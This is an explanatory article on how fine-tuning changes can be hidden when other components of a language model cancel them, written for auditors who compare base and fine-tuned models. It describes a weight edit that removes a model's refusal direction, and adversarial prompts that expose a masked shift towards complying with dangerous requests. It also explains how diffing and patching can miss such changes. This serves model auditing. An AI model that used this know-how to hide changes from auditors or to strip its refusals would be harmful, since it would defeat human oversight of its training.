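# When a fine-tuning change hidden by compensation can be judged harmless

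## What does it mean for a fine-tuning change to be hidden by compensation?

Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing language model, called the base model, to a new task, style or set of rules. The result is the fine-tuned model. The two models usually share an architecture and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Compensation hides a fine-tuning change when one part of the fine-tuned model behaves differently from its counterpart in the base model, but other parts cancel the difference before it reaches the output. The two models then give the same answers on ordinary prompts but compute them differently.

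This is a problem for auditors, who check what a round of training did to a model. Suppose an auditor finds an altered component but sees no effect on the model's answers. The alteration may be an inconsequential by-product of training, or something else in the model may be offsetting it, but only for the kind of text the auditor tried. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, make the general point that two models with identical input–output behaviour can run on very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

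### How a transformer adds up its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position. Compensation is possible because these components add to the vector rather than overwrite it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It uses "read" to mean that a component multiplies the current sum by a matrix of weights, and "write" to mean that the component adds its result to the sum.

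A component, for present purposes, is any part that adds an output of its own: a head, a neuron or a whole layer. After the last layer the stream at a given position is

final stream = token embedding + output of component 1 + output of component 2 + …

where the embedding is the vector that the token started with. To predict the next token, the model rescales this sum (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by one last matrix. That yields a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up afterwards, so every logit also splits into one contribution per component, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, spell out. The split is slightly idealised, because the rescaling factor depends on the whole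 stream and shifts a little when any part of it changes.

Fine-tuning can change the terms of a sum without changing the total. For example, if it makes one component add 2 more to a logit and another add 2 less, the logit stays the same. Similar cancellation may also occur in models that haven't been fine-tuned. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of attention heads and neurons that write the negative of information already in the residual stream, and noted that these might delete information only under certain conditions.

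If two contributions to the residual stream are exactly opposite vectors, they sum to zero and together have no effect on the rest of the model. If they cancel only along the direction that feeds one token's logit, a remainder stays in the stream and can shift other tokens' logits or alter what later components do.

### What diffing shows

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed. The kind that takes less effort compares outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the same text and subtracts the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's for each possible next token. Roughly, a positive difference means that fine-tuning made the token more likely relative to the others. This can detect smaller changes than reading the answers, since a logit can move considerably before a different token becomes the most likely.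 But it covers only the text that the auditor feeds in. Kocher and colleagues point out that finding a subtle, context-dependent change requires searching for particular contexts that may be rare or that nobody anticipated.

Internal diffing compares two models' activations, the values a model computes while producing an answer. In the simplest version, the auditor subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and token position. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this subtraction on unrelated text to recover the subject of a model's fine-tuning. More elaborate methods learn a shared dictionary of directions for the two models and look for entries that one model uses differently. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to fine-tuning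 that changes behaviour only in a narrow area. Such dictionaries produce false alarms. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and the method then reports an old feature as new.

When a change is compensated, comparing the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models shows no difference, but comparing their internals does, if the auditor looks in the right place. The two models' residual streams differ between the changed component and the compensator (whichever component cancels its effect). After the compensator the streams may agree again, so an auditor who compares only the final layer's stream could miss both components. Comparing the models component by component avoids this.

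### Ablation, patching, and two kinds of effect

After finding a difference, researchers intervene on a running model to learn what the difference does. In ablation, they replace a component's output and record what the model loses. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some unrelated text. Using output from unrelated text is called resample ablation.

Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, explains it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that activation inserted at the same layer and position. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activation carried the information that separates the two prompts. An auditor can also patch between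 models by keeping the prompt fixed and copying a component's activation from the base model into the fine-tuned one.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, patching and ablation measure different quantities, though people often treat them as rival measurements of a component's importance. The effect of a patch depends on how much the component's value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on its value on the current input. In one of the paper's constructions, the output flips only if a score shifts by more than 1. Ablating any single component shifts the score by ½, so every component looks dispensable, yet patching any one of them flips the output. Results from both methods are also limited to the inputs tested. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda,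 2024) stresses that patching results hold for the prompts in the experiment and don't support claims about behaviour on others.

Interventions also require us to distinguish direct from total effects. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output by itself, while its total effect also includes how later components react to it. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a small network in which A influences B both directly and through C. They note in a footnote that the indirect influence could in theory cancel the direct one, making the total effect zero, or even reverse its sign. To borrow an example from Rushing and Nanda, suppose an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later components have made up the other 0.3.

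### A toy example

Take a single score: the log-odds that a model complies with a certain kind of dangerous request instead of refusing it. A score of 0 means even chances, and a negative score means that refusal is more likely. Fine-tuning has changed the score in two places:

fine-tuned score = base score + 2a(x) − 2b(x)

Here x is the input. The changed component reads a feature a, and the compensator reads a feature b. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents as a number. Suppose a measures how much the request is about medicines, and b measures how much English medical vocabulary the text contains. In the auditor's test prompts, a and b are equal. A question about the weather has a = b = 0, and a question about painkillers has a = b = 1. For the painkiller question, the two effects sum to 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, so the fine-tuned model gives exactly the same score as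 the base model, and comparing their outputs shows no difference.

Patching the components one at a time reveals the changes. On the painkiller question, replacing the changed component's activation with the base model's removes the +2 and lowers the score by 2. Doing the same for the compensator raises the score by 2, and replacing both activations leaves it unchanged. An auditor who tried only the first patch might conclude that the changed component contributes a lot to the model's ordinary answers, when in those answers it only offsets the compensator.

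There are three ways for the balance to fail.

An unfamiliar input can activate one feature without the other. If someone asks about painkillers in Welsh, with no English medical terms, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the score rises by 2. The effect on behaviour depends on the starting score. A rise from −5 to −3 increases the chance of compliance from about 0.7% to 4.7%, while a rise from −1 to +1 increases it from 27% to 73%. The reverse can also happen. A hospital drama full of drug names, but with no question about medicines, might have a = 0 and b = 1. The score then falls by 2, and the fine-tuned model refuses more than the base model would.

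An adversary searches for the input that makes a − b largest, perhaps by repeating the request in several languages while misspelling every English drug name. If the search raises a to 3 and holds b at 0.5, the shift is 2 × 3 − 2 × 0.5 = +5. If both features always stay between 0 and 1, the shift cannot exceed +2. The auditor therefore needs to know the largest a − b that any input can produce, which an average over unusual prompts does not measure.

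Later training can weaken the compensator. Suppose further fine-tuning on an unrelated subject shrinks its coefficient from 2 to 1.2. The ordinary painkiller question, with a = b = 1, now gives 2 − 1.2 = +0.8. The shift appears without a strange prompt, so the auditor's original test would catch it if anyone ran it again. Shrinking both coefficients to 1.2 would not have shifted the answer to that question, because the two would still cancel. The danger is a change that affects one coefficient more than the other, which could also happen when the weights are rounded to make the model cheaper to run.

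### Self-repair, trained offsets and function-preserving changes

The formula does not say where the cancelling term came from, and the risks depend on that.

Self-repair happens within a single run, when later components react to a disturbance in an earlier one and partly restore the output. The base model already has this capacity, which did not develop in response to this particular change. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds some amount to a logit and a later one that reads this contribution and adds −0.7 times as much. If fine-tuning raised the early component's contribution by 2, the later component's would change by −1.4, so the change would have a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.6. Because the later component reads what the changed component wrote, and not a separate property of the text, this cancellation can also happen on unfamiliar inputs, at least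 while the reaction stays proportional. In measurements, however, self-repair is incomplete and erratic. The name may be misleading because it suggests a purpose, and some of the effect appears to be a by-product of how the model rescales its residual stream.

A trained offset is a cancelling contribution that training has written into the weights, like the compensator in the toy example. Such an offset can arise when training penalises departures from the old answers on a set of ordinary prompts. Training then adjusts the weights until those departures are small, and a compensator that matches the changed component on those prompts is enough to keep the penalty small. The procedure does not constrain a − b on other prompts. People who study causation statistically often assume that two causal paths will not cancel exactly, because that would take a coincidence. That assumption is much less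 justified when a process adjusts one path to offset the other, as training can do.

A cancellation can be partly self-repair and partly a trained offset, for example if fine-tuning strengthens a reaction that the base model already had.

A function-preserving change is stricter than either because it leaves the output identical on every possible input. Elhage and colleagues give the example of rotating the residual stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, which changes nearly every weight but leaves the model's behaviour the same. In the toy example, this means b equals a for all inputs, because the two components read the same feature. No Welsh prompt or adversarial search can then reveal the change. Later training could still do so, since a coefficient of 1.2 on the compensator would leave 0.8a behind. Whether an auditor should care about this sort of difference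 is a separate question.

A trained offset and a function-preserving change can both give a difference of zero on every prompt in a finite set. Only an argument from the weights, such as the algebra of the rotation, can show that the difference is also zero on untested inputs.

### Harmless for which inputs, and after which changes?

Calling a change "harmless" therefore requires specifying at least the behaviour being measured, the tolerance (the largest acceptable shift in that behaviour), the range of inputs, and the range of later changes to the weights.

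In the toy example, the compensator's coefficient, c, starts at 2. The change is harmless over a given range if the shift 2a − cb stays within the tolerance, in either direction, for every input and every value of c in that range. With a tolerance of 0.5, the change passes on ordinary prompts, where a and b are equal and never exceed 1, as long as c stays at 2. It still passes if later training lowers c to 1.5, but fails if c reaches 1.2. If the range also includes Welsh prompts, the change fails even when the weights stay the same. These verdicts are consistent because each applies to a different range.

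The right range depends on how people will use the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers with frozen weights can ignore later training, but it still has to consider whatever its users type. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune or compress the model, so the range of later changes becomes very wide. A company that keeps its weights private may still update them, and an evaluation then describes an earlier version of the model. Barez and colleagues write that the evaluation's guarantees decay as the weights change.

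Further training may shift the behaviour of any model, compensated or not. To learn what the hidden change contributed, the auditor has to give the base model the same further training and compare the two results. Without that comparison, the auditor can't tell whether a rise of 0.8 came from the weakened compensator or would have happened in the base model anyway.

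## How do other components cancel a change, and how completely?

Most of what researchers know about cancellation comes from ablating parts of trained models and measuring how later components respond. These experiments involve no fine-tuning, so they give auditors only indirect evidence. They show how well a model's existing components compensate for a disturbance, which roughly indicates how much of a fine-tuning change self-repair could hide. There is less evidence about trained offsets, which these experiments don't cover.

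### The first experiments

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads something like "Alice and Tom opened the shop, and Tom handed the keys to" and should continue with "Alice". Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Ablating them does much less damage than their contribution suggests, because heads in later layers make up for the loss.

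McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, although it should fall by at least that much because ablation also removes an input to later layers.

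When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also did so less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where both were strongest. Past the thirteenth of the model's 32 layers, the average response was always smaller than the loss.

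The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, which was a popular explanation for compensation at the time. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which might teach the rest to cover for them. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

They also used a small model to distinguish erasure from backup. Its output y is the sum of a component's value x and a later response f. With erasure, f = −x, so the output is zero whether or not the component works. With a backup, f is zero when x has its normal value u and becomes u when x is missing, so the output stays at u. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only the model with a backup used the information in x.

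*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of the erasing parts does, a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love". The head detects this, attends to where "love" appeared earlier, and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

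The head repairs damage as a side effect, because when an ablation removes the components that were promoting a word, the head has nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and recorded how each later component's contribution changed. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend less to a name the more strongly the name movers predict it. When the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it to the output.

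The 39% figure comes from one task in one small model. But both kinds of head respond to how strongly the model is already predicting something, which suggests they could offset an increase as well as a loss. This matters because fine-tuning often strengthens a component instead of removing it.

### How much gets repaired?

The work so far used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether self-repair happens on ordinary text, and how reliably. They ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, running Pythia-1B, for example, on a million tokens of the text it had trained on. For each head and token they computed

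self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

where the logit belongs to the correct next token. For the head in the earlier example, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for such a head would mean that later components had made the damage worse.

Many heads in the later layers showed some repair. To the researchers' surprise, so did heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no attention head or MLP comes afterwards to react. What remained was layer normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

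change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda closely examined one head in Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that head mattered most, S/S′ exceeded 1 for about 91% of tokens under resample ablation and for all of them when the head's output was replaced with zeros.

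The researchers estimate that normalisation restores perhaps 30% of a head's direct effect, though elsewhere in the paper they give the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The estimate is uncertain under either definition. They kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and cut off individual values below 0% and above 100% because the raw ratios were so extreme. They note that the result could even mean that in 30% of cases, normalisation repairs more than the head contributed.

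The formula is more useful to an auditor than the percentage. It also covers a fine-tuning change that lengthens the stream, which shrinks all the existing logits slightly. But the model's answer usually depends on the gap between two logits, such as those of a word that begins a refusal and a word that begins an answer. Rescaling changes that gap by (S/S′ − 1) times its original size, so it contributes almost nothing if the two logits were almost equal to begin with. Normalisation therefore offers the least protection on borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the answer.

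The remaining repair came from later heads and MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in the final MLP layer to a few erasure neurons, which normally oppose a head's contribution and oppose it less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron restored 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The most helpful neurons varied by token. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. An auditor who identifies a compensator on one set of prompts may therefore not have found the one that matters on another.

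Repair also varied greatly from token to token. Two heads in Pythia-410M looked well repaired on average, but on individual tokens the later components sometimes did almost nothing and sometimes overcorrected, so that the model did better without the head. Another head had sizeable direct effects that weren't clearly related to the damage from ablating it. Some heads with basic functions, such as tracking the previous token, didn't seem to be repaired at all, although Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal.

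This scatter is a problem for any test that reports an average. Suppose a fine-tuning change adds 1 to a logit on every prompt, and later components subtract 0.2 on half the prompts and 1.8 on the other half. The average shift is zero, but the logit has moved by 0.8 on every prompt. An auditor would need the spread of the shifts, or at least their average absolute size.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these findings to fine-tuning. First, ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that this causes some apparent self-repair. Fine-tuning changes are often smaller, and the rest of the network trains along with them. Second, most of the evidence comes from removing something, while fine-tuning can also make a component add an unwanted contribution. When Rushing and Nanda fed a head's own output back into its input, some heads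 wrote less, in proportion to the amount added, but others wrote more. Heads could respond in either way to an unwanted contribution from a changed component.

### What compensators do before anything goes wrong

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that compensators were counteracting the component all along, rather than switching on in response to damage, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

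An ordinary ablation can't settle this, because it gives one measurement before and one after. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed the signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models from different families whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. The researchers set those core neurons to a series of values indexed by λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value it would take on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway, with no information about which statement the model is reading. They then measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons and other directions in the weights) contributed to the correct verdict. If a unit switches on only when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If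 it was pushing all along, the contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core signal is absent, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of these, which means they counteracted the signal, and positive for the other 16, which passed it along. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between reasonably well.

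Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.3 and γ = −0.5. In the normal model, at λ = 1, it contributes −0.2, which counts slightly against the verdict. Removing the signal changes its contribution to +0.3. The same rule produces both values, even though the unit appears to have begun compensating for the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because they write words related to truth and falsehood, so 52 out of 81 is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general. The response is also linear only for λ between −1 and 1, and levels off beyond that range. The same responses appeared in the models' base versions, so instruction tuning did not create them. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked, far less than the share in Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Part of the gap may arise because changing a neuron or two alters the length of the residual stream less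 than ablating a whole attention head does.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, the correct name normally leads its rival by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers changed that lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant because they do little in the intact model and start to matter when the name movers fail. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model.

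The two accounts can both describe the same unit. A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 0, so it would count as dormant by Gong and colleagues' measure while following Ahmad and colleagues' straight line. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 Small name task and found that seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line, all seven as counterweights.

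Fine-tuning may change a component by 10% or 20%. A backup that activates only after complete failure would not respond to such a change, but a counterweight would remove a roughly constant fraction of it. If the counterweights together remove 70% of a small change, 30% still reaches the output. Self-repair of this kind therefore makes a change look smaller but doesn't normally hide it completely. If an auditor finds a large internal change but no measurable shift in output on any of thousands of varied prompts, self-repair alone is an unlikely explanation. A trained offset, or a change in something the output doesn't depend on, would be a better guess.

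Counterweights can also run out. The mechanism in *Copy Suppression* can raise a logit only by as much as the heads were suppressing it, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports this limit in Pythia-410M. The experiment removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal while the remaining suppression shrank, and by the tenth there was almost none left to release. The paper also found repair in other model families, but the amounts can't be compared directly because it did not equalise how much was removed from each model.

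Whether a component compensates depends on more than the size of the disturbance. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage as removing the name movers, the known backup heads no longer stood out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise finds that compensation in an image-recognition network of a different design depends on what the removed block was computing, not on the disturbance's size. So a model that compensates well for the loss of one component may compensate poorly for an equally large change to another.

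### Recovery from corrupted text

A disturbance can also come from outside the model. When people misspell words or scanners drop them, the model often still gives the right answer. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how this happens in small transformers they trained on number sequences and in five pretrained language models of up to 32 billion parameters. They consider it related to self-repair but distinct from it, since the damage is in the text and every component still works. For an auditor, it is a closer analogy than self-repair in one respect, because the input is strange but the model's weights are intact.

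Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or scrambled part of each input in ways that left the correct answer unchanged. They then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, position by position, to see where the damage mattered. In the first layer of their larger small model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring a clean one. A few layers later, restoring clean positions had the larger effect, and by the end nearly all of the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed the same broad pattern. Switching off some or all of the attention heads in any single layer of the small model barely affected its accuracy, so the repair did not depend on any one layer's heads.

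Recovery was far from complete, and accuracy fell steadily as the corruption increased. Successes and failures differed partly in how the later layers responded. Garg and Beck moved the model's internal state step by step from its clean value to its corrupted value, and compared the change in the answer's logit with a straight-line forecast. For small steps, the forecast worked whether or not the model recovered. At full corruption, by the final layer, the error was roughly six to eight times larger for inputs on which the model failed than for inputs on which it recovered. Ahmad and colleagues ran different experiments but also found that the response is orderly for moderate disturbances and not for large ones. Measurements of a compensator on ordinary prompts may therefore be a poor guide to what it does on very unusual ones.

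Failures were also partly predictable. A simple classifier using only the first layer's activations ranked a failed input above a successful one 78% of the time, on average across the pretrained models. The 10% of inputs it ranked riskiest included between 16% and 33% of the failures. This is better than chance and could help an auditor choose which prompts to examine first, but the classifier would still miss most failures.

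Finally, Garg and Beck showed that fine-tuning can strengthen recovery. They trained the small model on sequences with half the positions corrupted. Before this training, its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Afterwards, 90% had to be corrupted to cause the same drop, and the model lost almost no accuracy on clean sequences. Training on sequences with 90% corruption worked much less well and cut clean accuracy to 60%. Training therefore changes how well a model compensates, whether or not anyone intends it to, so an auditor can't assume that the fine-tuned model recovers as well as the base model did.

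### Offsets that training builds

Self-repair uses responses that the base model already had. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of safety training, can help show whether training itself produces opposing changes. A developer gives the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The method also compares the model's probabilities with those of the starting model, which discourages the model from moving too far from where it started.

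Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested an earlier suggestion that DPO reduces toxic language mainly by lowering the activations of a few "toxic" neurons. In each of four models, they trained a classifier to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to toxic text, and selected the 256 neurons whose output pointed most strongly along it. They then set those neurons to their post-DPO activations and left the rest of the original model unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

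The rest came from tiny shifts in the activations of neurons throughout the network. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, which can be negative in these models. The neurons that reduced the toxicity signal therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether the vector points towards toxicity or away from it and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the activations of those pointing towards toxicity and raised the activations of those pointing away. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group contained about a quarter of the toxicity-reducing neurons. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity more than DPO itself in two of the models and almost as much in the other two.

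The patched models could beat DPO because the four groups leave out the neurons that raised the toxicity signal. Between 52% and 58% of neurons lowered the signal after DPO, and nearly all the others raised it. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a delicate balance. The split alone is weak evidence for that, because random drift in a few hundred thousand neurons would also send about half of them in each direction. Patching the neurons that had raised the signal made the original model more toxic, which is stronger evidence. So some of the changes DPO makes do promote toxicity, but other changes outweigh them, whether or not training coordinated the two.

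They conclude that DPO only "thinly" masks the harmful capability, and that a small disruption anywhere in the network might bring it back. The second part is a prediction, which they did not test. Their measurements also rely on a single direction for toxicity. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, a neuron could lower toxicity along one and raise it along another, and the tidy groups broke down. And DPO was supposed to change the output, so this isn't a case of two changes cancelling to nothing. What carries over to an auditor's problem is that fine-tuning can spread an offset across thousands of neurons, none of which would attract attention alone. (Training meant to remove knowledge can also add neurons that merely hide it.)

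In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more directly. They deliberately made a harmful change to a model's weights, then found that ordinary training restored the model's behaviour without removing the change.

The harmful change was an edit that suppresses refusal. Researchers can find a direction d in a model's residual stream that separates harmful requests from harmless ones by averaging the activations for each kind of request and subtracting one average from the other. The model uses this direction to determine whether to refuse. The full edit replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW, so these matrices can no longer write along d. Glass and colleagues applied the full edit to three Llama models and a weaker, tuned version to Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. On 100 harmful requests, the average refusal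 rate fell from 0.90 to 0.06.

Next they trained the edited models in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They used 262,144 examples from a general collection and estimate that about 0.1% of them, a few hundred, were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. As a control, they also gave the unedited models the same SFT.

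| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Unedited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

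Supervised training brought the average refusal rate back to 0.61 while undoing almost none of the edit. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along d before the edit, after it, and after training. In the runs where refusal was edited out before supervised training, training restored an average of 1.0% of what the edit had removed, and never as much as 2%. Across all 20 training runs, which include RLHF and a second kind of edit, the average was 0.4%. Training changed the weights along d more than along a typical random direction, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the one the edit had erased.

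Refusal must therefore have returned by another route, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. It might reuse existing circuits or rely on new ones, and it could involve changes outside the attention and MLP output matrices, the only matrices they examined. They suggest that refusal no longer depends on d. If so, steering the model along d again wouldn't switch refusal off, but they didn't test this.

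RLHF left the average at 0.07, but it used different data, fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower, so this doesn't show that RLHF is gentler in general. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods. They think an edit's survival depends mainly on how strongly the training data oppose it. The second edit, which made answers shorter, partly supports this. Few of the training examples opposed it, and on average it mostly survived supervised training, although it disappeared in SOLAR. Glass and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by varying the number of refusals in the data.

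The experiment differs from the usual audit in two ways. The harmful edit and the training that masked it were separate steps, whereas a single round of fine-tuning might produce both. The masking also came from examples of refusal rather than from a penalty for departing from the old answers. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can restore much of a behaviour while leaving an edit against it almost entirely in place, even if nobody intends it.

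### What the refusal rates leave open

SOLAR would be the easiest of the five models to pass by mistake, because its refusal rate was 0.60 originally and 0.62 after the edit and supervised training. The same training raised the unedited SOLAR's rate to 0.79, so the edited model still refuses 17 fewer requests in every 100 than it would have without the edit. A comparison with the original model doesn't show this difference, because the training also made SOLAR refuse more for reasons unrelated to the edit.

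Even equal refusal rates wouldn't show that the two models behave alike. The original SOLAR refused 60 of the 100 requests and the retrained one refused 62. Those could be nearly the same requests, but the overlap could also be as small as 22, in which case the retrained model would answer 38 requests that the original refused. An auditor has to compare the two models request by request to find out.

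Glass and colleagues also didn't test whether the restored refusal survives disguised requests, persuasion, further training or compression. They used only plainly worded harmful requests. So it is unknown whether the new route to refusal works as widely as the old one. If some kinds of request fail to trigger it, the model may rarely refuse them, because the edit is still in place and the edited models refused only about 6 harmful requests in 100 before the supervised training.

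## Can unfamiliar or adversarial inputs make the change visible?

Yes, if the changed component and the compensator respond to different properties of the text. Suppose fine-tuning has shifted some score, such as the log-odds of complying with a dangerous request, and write the shift as

shift(x) = u(x) + v(x)

where u(x) is what the changed component adds on input x, relative to the base model, and v(x) is what the compensator adds. In the toy example, u was 2a and v was −2b. An auditor who finds no shift on a set of test prompts has learned that v = −u on those prompts. This is evidence about other prompts only if the two components respond to the same features there as well.

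Two features can match on every test prompt because they are the same feature, or because nobody included a prompt that separates them. An auditor can't tell which by adding more prompts of the same kind. In the toy example, a single Welsh question about medicines reveals a difference that ten thousand English ones would not show.

Self-repair should carry over to new prompts more reliably because it reacts to the changed component's own output. But Garg and Beck's experiments with corrupted text suggest that it also has limits.

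### Why a small average doesn't limit the worst case

Suppose the average absolute shift over a large set of ordinary prompts is 0.01. At most 0.01/5, or 0.2%, of those prompts can have a shift of 5 or more, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01. Large shifts must therefore be rare, but a rare shift can still be very large. An average of 0.01 is consistent with a shift of 5 on one prompt in 500, or a shift of 500 on one in 50,000. A shift of 5 would raise the base model's chance of complying with a request from 0.7% to 50%.

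Even the limit on frequency applies only to prompts from the same source as the test set. If the users change, or one of them starts searching for prompts that make the change visible, the 0.2% could become any percentage.

Limiting the worst case takes an extra assumption about how fast the shift can vary between inputs. The usual one is a Lipschitz bound. A function has Lipschitz constant L if, in the definition that *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) uses, the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. For the shift, this gives

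|shift(x)| ≤ |shift(tested prompt)| + L × distance from x to the tested prompt

If the auditor measured a shift of 0.1, L is 2 and the tolerance is 0.5, then every input within a distance of 0.2 is safe.

It is difficult to find a value of L small enough to be useful. Text changes by whole tokens, so the guaranteed distance must be at least as large as the gap between two tokens' embeddings, or the guarantee covers no new text. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that self-attention usually has no finite constant over all possible inputs, because the bound grows with the length of the text and the size of its vectors. Real inputs are bounded, so a finite constant exists in practice, but it may be very large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) explains that constants add when two functions are added and multiply when one function feeds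 into another. If each of 32 layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, the whole model might multiply it by about 4.3 billion.

The addition rule also gives a loose bound when comparing two models, because it bounds the constant of their difference by the sum of their separate constants. If the models are identical, their difference is zero everywhere, but the rule still gives twice the constant of one model.

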